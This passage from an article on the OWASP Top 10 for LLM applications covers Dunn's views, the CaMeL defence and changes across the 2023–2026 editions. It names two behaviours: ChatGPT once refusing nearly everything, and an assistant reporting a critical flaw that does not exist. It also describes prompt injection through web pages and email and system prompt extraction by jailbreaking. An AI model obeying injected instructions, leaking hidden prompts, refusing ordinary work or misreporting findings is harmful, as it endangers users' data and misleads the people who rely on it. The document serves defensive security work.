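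One answer is to recruit more people with different ideas. When ITSPmagazine interviewed Dunn, she was helping set up a healthcare track for HackAPrompt 2.0, a competition in which people attack AI systems. Entrants would try to break into a health assistant and a database of protected health information, and researchers would use the results to build better defences.

### Whether a complete fix exists

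Asked how organisations could harden their LLMs, Dunn said that many defences exist but "there's no 100 percent foolproof way". She called the problem "an architecture issue" and said that, until people redesign LLMs, "there is no way to solve for this currently". The episode notes paraphrase this as a quotation beginning "There's no absolute fix", but those words aren't in the transcript. Dunn also said that developers can reduce hallucinations, the false statements that LLMs make up, but can't eliminate them.

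This is well supported for today's models. Version 1.1 says there is no foolproof prevention within the LLM. The 2025 edition says only that it is unclear whether foolproof methods exist. David C thinks there's a good chance that developers will never fix prompt injection as thoroughly as they fixed SQL injection. He is especially wary of filters that block known attack phrases, since attackers can reword an attack in endless ways, and of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

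But Dunn's claim is too strong if it means that developers have to wait for a new kind of LLM. David C recommends limiting what the rest of the system can do, with ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. He likes a rule from a discussion on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when an LLM reads material from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A stranger who sends an email shouldn't be able to use the recipient's private tools, so a model reading that email shouldn't either.

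David C credits Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, with one of the first major publications on this approach. Their 2025 defence, CaMeL, leaves the models unchanged and divides the work between two of them. One receives only the user's request and plans the task as a short program. The other processes untrusted material such as web pages, but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any step that would send data somewhere it shouldn't go.

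CaMeL prevents instructions in a web page from adding "send an email" to a plan that didn't include it, even if they completely fool the second model. The instructions can still make that model write a false summary, and someone has to write the rules about where data may go. CaMeL is therefore a strong defence against some of the harm from prompt injection, but it doesn't make the model harder to fool.

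OWASP's project leaders now give similar advice. According to ReversingLabs, they recommend in the 2026 edition that developers stop trying to build a model that nobody can manipulate, and instead build the surrounding system so that a manipulated model can't break anything critical.

All of these defences make an application less useful, a problem Dunn raised in both interviews. In the first, she asked how useful an application would be once its developers had added so many guardrails that it was no longer creative. In the second, she recalled a period when ChatGPT seemed to refuse everything, and she often couldn't tell why. The loss with CaMeL is fairly modest by comparison. Debenedetti and colleagues report that it completed 77% of the tasks in a benchmark for AI agents, against 84% for a system with no defence. Some applications may have no acceptable balance between security and usefulness.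 David C says that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for an LLM.

Dunn also thinks a human has to stay in the loop, partly because LLMs fail so often even when no one is attacking them. While working on a glossary for OWASP, she gave ChatGPT a list of 70 terms and asked it to check the definitions and remove duplicates. It treated similar terms as duplicates and returned a list of ten.

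## How the list is chosen and what changed in 2025 and 2026

The volunteers behind the Top 10 cut a long list down to ten by vote. Dunn described the process to ITSPmagazine in early 2025. The group takes the current list and asks whether anyone wants to add to it and whether everyone agrees with what is there. Members then answer polls and vote. If people still disagree, they look for a resolution, and Wilson keeps the discussion productive. Dunn called this "very democratic" and said "it's not us choosing this as the top 10". She gave no example of a dispute, so it's hard to tell how often a vote settles one and how often Wilson does.

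The voters are whoever chooses to take part. Lambros, who joined near the end of the 2025 revision, said that OWASP values people's views whether they arrive early or late. This openness brings in expertise that a small committee would miss, but it also lets in people with something to sell. OWASP (2024) announced the 2025 edition along with the project's first 11 sponsors, all security companies. One of them, PromptArmor, said it contributed threat intelligence to the list. There is no sign that a sponsor got an entry moved, but a company that sells a defence against a risk has an interest in seeing that risk ranked highly.

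### Why the list stops at ten

Volunteers argued at length about whether to make the list longer. Dunn felt strongly that it should stay at ten, because a reader can work through ten risks and decide which matter most, while a list of 20 is too daunting to start. The list is a starting point, and she didn't claim that it covers every risk.

This is a good argument for a document meant to raise awareness. But a serious risk in eleventh place gets no entry, and a company that builds its tests around the list may never look for it. Model theft had its own entry in 2023, in tenth place. In 2025, the team merged it into unbounded consumption, which covers excessive use of a model. That category fits a thief who copies a model's behaviour by sending it huge numbers of questions, but it fits much less well when an employee copies the model file from a server, because that theft involves no questions.

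OWASP limits such losses by widening the existing entries. For 2026, according to Respan, the team put instructions hidden in images or audio under prompt injection, and fine-tuning that removes a model's safety behaviour under data and model poisoning. It reasoned that thin new categories would split up the list for no gain. But wider entries weaken Dunn's case a little, because the ten headings now cover more than ten tasks. A developer working through improper output handling, for example, now has to consider browsers, command-line terminals and code written by AI assistants.

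### The three editions compared

The table follows Respan's mapping of the three editions and gives each risk's place on the list.

| Risk, under its latest name | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 3 (training data poisoning) | 4 | 5 |
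| Unbounded consumption | 4 (model denial of service) | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 (overreliance) | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure | – | 7 (system prompt leakage) | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 2 (insecure output handling) | 5 | 10 |
| Insecure plugin design | 7 | Merged | – |
| Model theft | 10 | Merged | – |

OWASP numbers its entries by rank, so the same code can refer to different risks in different years. LLM06 was sensitive information disclosure in 2023, excessive agency in 2025 and unbounded consumption in 2026, so anyone reading an old test report needs to know which year's list it used.

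Improper output handling has fallen furthest, from second to fifth to tenth. Patel told ReversingLabs that it dropped "because everything above it got more urgent", so its lower rank doesn't mean that it has become safer. A developer could sensibly fix it first, because its defences are fairly dependable. Poisoning has slipped one place each time, from third to fourth to fifth, and in 2026 only because excessive agency overtook it.

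### What changed in 2025

Dunn told ITSPmagazine that the team had merged insecure plugin design into supply chain, the entry on risks from third-party models, data and software. Respan divides it between supply chain and excessive agency, which makes more sense. A plugin from a dishonest developer is a supply chain problem, but even an honest developer's plugin has excessive agency if it can delete a customer's files when the application only needs to read them. Dunn was going through the whole list quickly and probably left out the part about excessive agency.

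The mergers made room for two new entries. One is system prompt leakage, which Dunn described as someone extracting the prompts a developer has given the model, typically by jailbreaking it. According to OWASP's announcement, volunteers asked for this entry because real attacks had shown that developers couldn't rely on those prompts staying secret. If a developer puts a database password in the system prompt so the model can look up orders, an attacker who gets the model to repeat its instructions also gets the password. The developer should keep the password out of the prompt.

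In 2026, OWASP renamed this entry hidden context exposure and extended it to cover everything an application gives the model without showing the user, including descriptions of the tools the model can call. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a guide from the security vendor Invicti, quotes the document's advice to "design under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable".

The other new entry concerns vectors and embeddings. A vector is a list of numbers that embedding produces from text, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A RAG application compares vectors to find the documents closest in meaning to a user's question. Dunn explained the entry only by connecting it to RAG, and OWASP's announcement says that volunteers had asked for guidance on securing such systems. Respan points out that many of these weaknesses don't require a malicious instruction. If two companies'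 documents share one database and the search doesn't check who owns them, an ordinary question from one company can retrieve the other's files. An attacker who obtains the vectors may also be able to reconstruct some of the original text.

The team renamed overreliance as misinformation, which shifted the focus from the user's trust to the model's false output. Lambros told ITSPmagazine that the original list had been more about technical risks to models, and that this entry showed how much people had come to depend on LLMs for communication and decisions. The team also broadened denial of service into unbounded consumption, which covers unexpected bills as well as crashes, yet the entry fell from fourth place to tenth.

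### Incident data in the 2026 edition

OWASP (2026) dates the new edition 3 August 2026 on its download page. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives 4 August, the date OWASP first put on the document's cover. The press announcement came on 2 September, a month after the list came out. According to OWASP, people downloaded the list more than 10,000 times in the first 48 hours.

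Earlier editions relied on the judgement of volunteers. For 2026, the team also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the team built classifiers to read the records and sort them by risk. Of these records, 6,639, or 86%, had enough detail to be sorted. Wilson said this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to affect its decisions.

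The vote still counted for 75% of the ranking and incident data for 25%. The project leaders reasoned that one noisy year of data shouldn't outweigh the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. They say 25% is enough to move an entry by a tier when the vote and the data differ widely.

Prompt injection was an immediate test of this arrangement. Practitioners voted it first, but it would not have made the top ten based on the number of incidents alone.

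A simple weighted average of ranks is unlikely to have kept prompt injection in first place. If it came first in the vote and eleventh by incidents, the best place outside the top ten, its weighted rank would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, where OWASP found that the vote and the incident record agreed, would take first place with a weighted rank of 2 if it came second on both.

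The team may instead have combined scores that show how large each lead was. On a scale of 100, a risk with a perfect vote and no incidents would score 75. It would beat a risk that scored 60 in the vote and 100 on incidents, for a combined score of 70. Invicti gives another possible reason, that the team adjusted for how hard people defend against prompt injection. If it did so on top of the weighting, the 75/25 split is only a rough guide to how the team reached the final order.

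### What incident reports miss

OWASP calls this explanation a "defense effect". According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP argues in the document that teams fight injection hard, "so fewer clean exploits reach a public database", and that the public count therefore understates the risk. This is plausible but convenient, because a risk that wasn't very serious would also have a low count.

Good defences may not explain all of it. Developers have known how to prevent SQL injection for decades, yet it still turns up constantly in public vulnerability databases. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are getting better at detecting them. He said that in 2023 the community thought careful developers could mostly avoid prompt injection, but this turned out to be false.

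The gaps in public reporting probably matter at least as much. A company whose internal chatbot leaks a file may have no reason to tell the public. Some victims never find out. Someone who asked for a summary of a web page and saw a broken picture would not know there was anything to report. And if hidden instructions make an assistant delete someone's email, the report may describe only the deletion, so the classifier could reasonably file the incident under excessive agency.

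Respan notes that OWASP's Top 10 for web applications draws on contributed data covering more than 2.8 million applications. A similar survey of LLM applications could provide better data by counting how many are open to prompt injection, whether or not anyone has attacked them yet.

Voters rated misinformation one of the least serious risks, but it was among the most common in the incident record, according to Respan. No other entry had a bigger gap. It finished seventh, two places higher than in 2025, which still seems low for a failure that appears so often in the record. Some of the gap may come from reporting, because anyone can spot an embarrassing false answer and send it to a database of AI harms. But voters may also have been thinking of chatbots, where a person reads the answer and can ignore it. Invicti gives the example of an engineer who spends three hours looking for a critical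 flaw that an AI assistant reported but that doesn't exist. An assistant with permission to change the company's code could do more damage.

### Why excessive agency rose

Excessive agency means giving an LLM application more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. It rose from eighth place in 2023 to sixth in 2025 and third in 2026. The 2024 announcement explained that developers were building systems that act with less human supervision. By 2026, both votes and incidents supported a high ranking. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most early LLM applications were chat windows or single-purpose tools, but that agents with memory and file access had since become normal.

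Agents also help explain why unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth, the largest climb in 2026. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, each of which may cost money. Limiting the number of requests doesn't help much if a single request can be expensive.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the high ranking of excessive agency. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs enough freedom to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it could make it less secure. But under OWASP's definition, access that a repair task needs isn't excessive. Maccherone's objection is stronger when the agent works out its own steps, because nobody can say in advance what the task will need. Even then, a developer can let the agent propose a repair and have separate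 software test it before it reaches customers.

OWASP now covers much of this subject in a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025. The LLM list covers a model as one component of an application, and the agentic list covers a model that uses tools, remembers earlier sessions and acts on its own. Many incidents involve both, so OWASP recommends reading the two lists together. A company that uses agents therefore has 20 entries to read, a number Dunn said would overwhelm her.

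### The wider project and Dunn's place in it

The second list belongs to the wider OWASP GenAI Security Project. OWASP counted more than 5,500 members in November 2024 and more than 30,000 in September 2026. The later figure is for LinkedIn members, and joining there takes one click, so it is a poor measure of how many people do the work. The project also publishes a directory of security products and a guide that matches its advice to other organisations' frameworks. In 2026 it took over the Agent Control Standard, which covers enforcing limits on agents while they run.

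Wilson has shared the leadership with Scott Clinton, whom OWASP called co-lead in 2024. OWASP called Wilson a co-chair of the project's board in a December 2025 release, and ReversingLabs still described him as co-chair after the 2026 list came out. But in its September 2026 announcement, OWASP calls Clinton chair and co-founder, and Wilson the founder of the Top 10 and a board member.

Dunn told ITSPmagazine that she helped Clinton try to record every reference to the Top 10. Such a record would show how widely the list is cited, though a company can cite it without fixing anything. She also worked on OWASP's glossary and, outside OWASP, on the healthcare track for HackAPrompt 2.0. The OWASP AI Exchange, a separate OWASP project, lists her as a contributor.

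She is less closely connected with the agentic work. She praised the talent in that group but deferred to Lambros, a member, when discussing its work. She said that whenever she joined one of the project's teams, she pushed it to make tools people could use, because there was already plenty of "puffy high level guidance".

OWASP's download page for the 2026 list names no contributors, so it doesn't settle whether Dunn worked on that edition.

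Dunn was particularly pleased that the project's subject had brought machine learning specialists and security staff together. Before ChatGPT, she said, companies kept the two groups apart, and the machine learning specialists often skipped basic precautions such as checking who was allowed to use a system. They also tended to imagine clever theoretical attacks, when most real attackers want money. Now the two groups were teaching each other. She had seen newcomers to OWASP's channels arrive with firm opinions and start arguing at once, and she advised them to read the earlier discussions and follow the chat first, as she had done.
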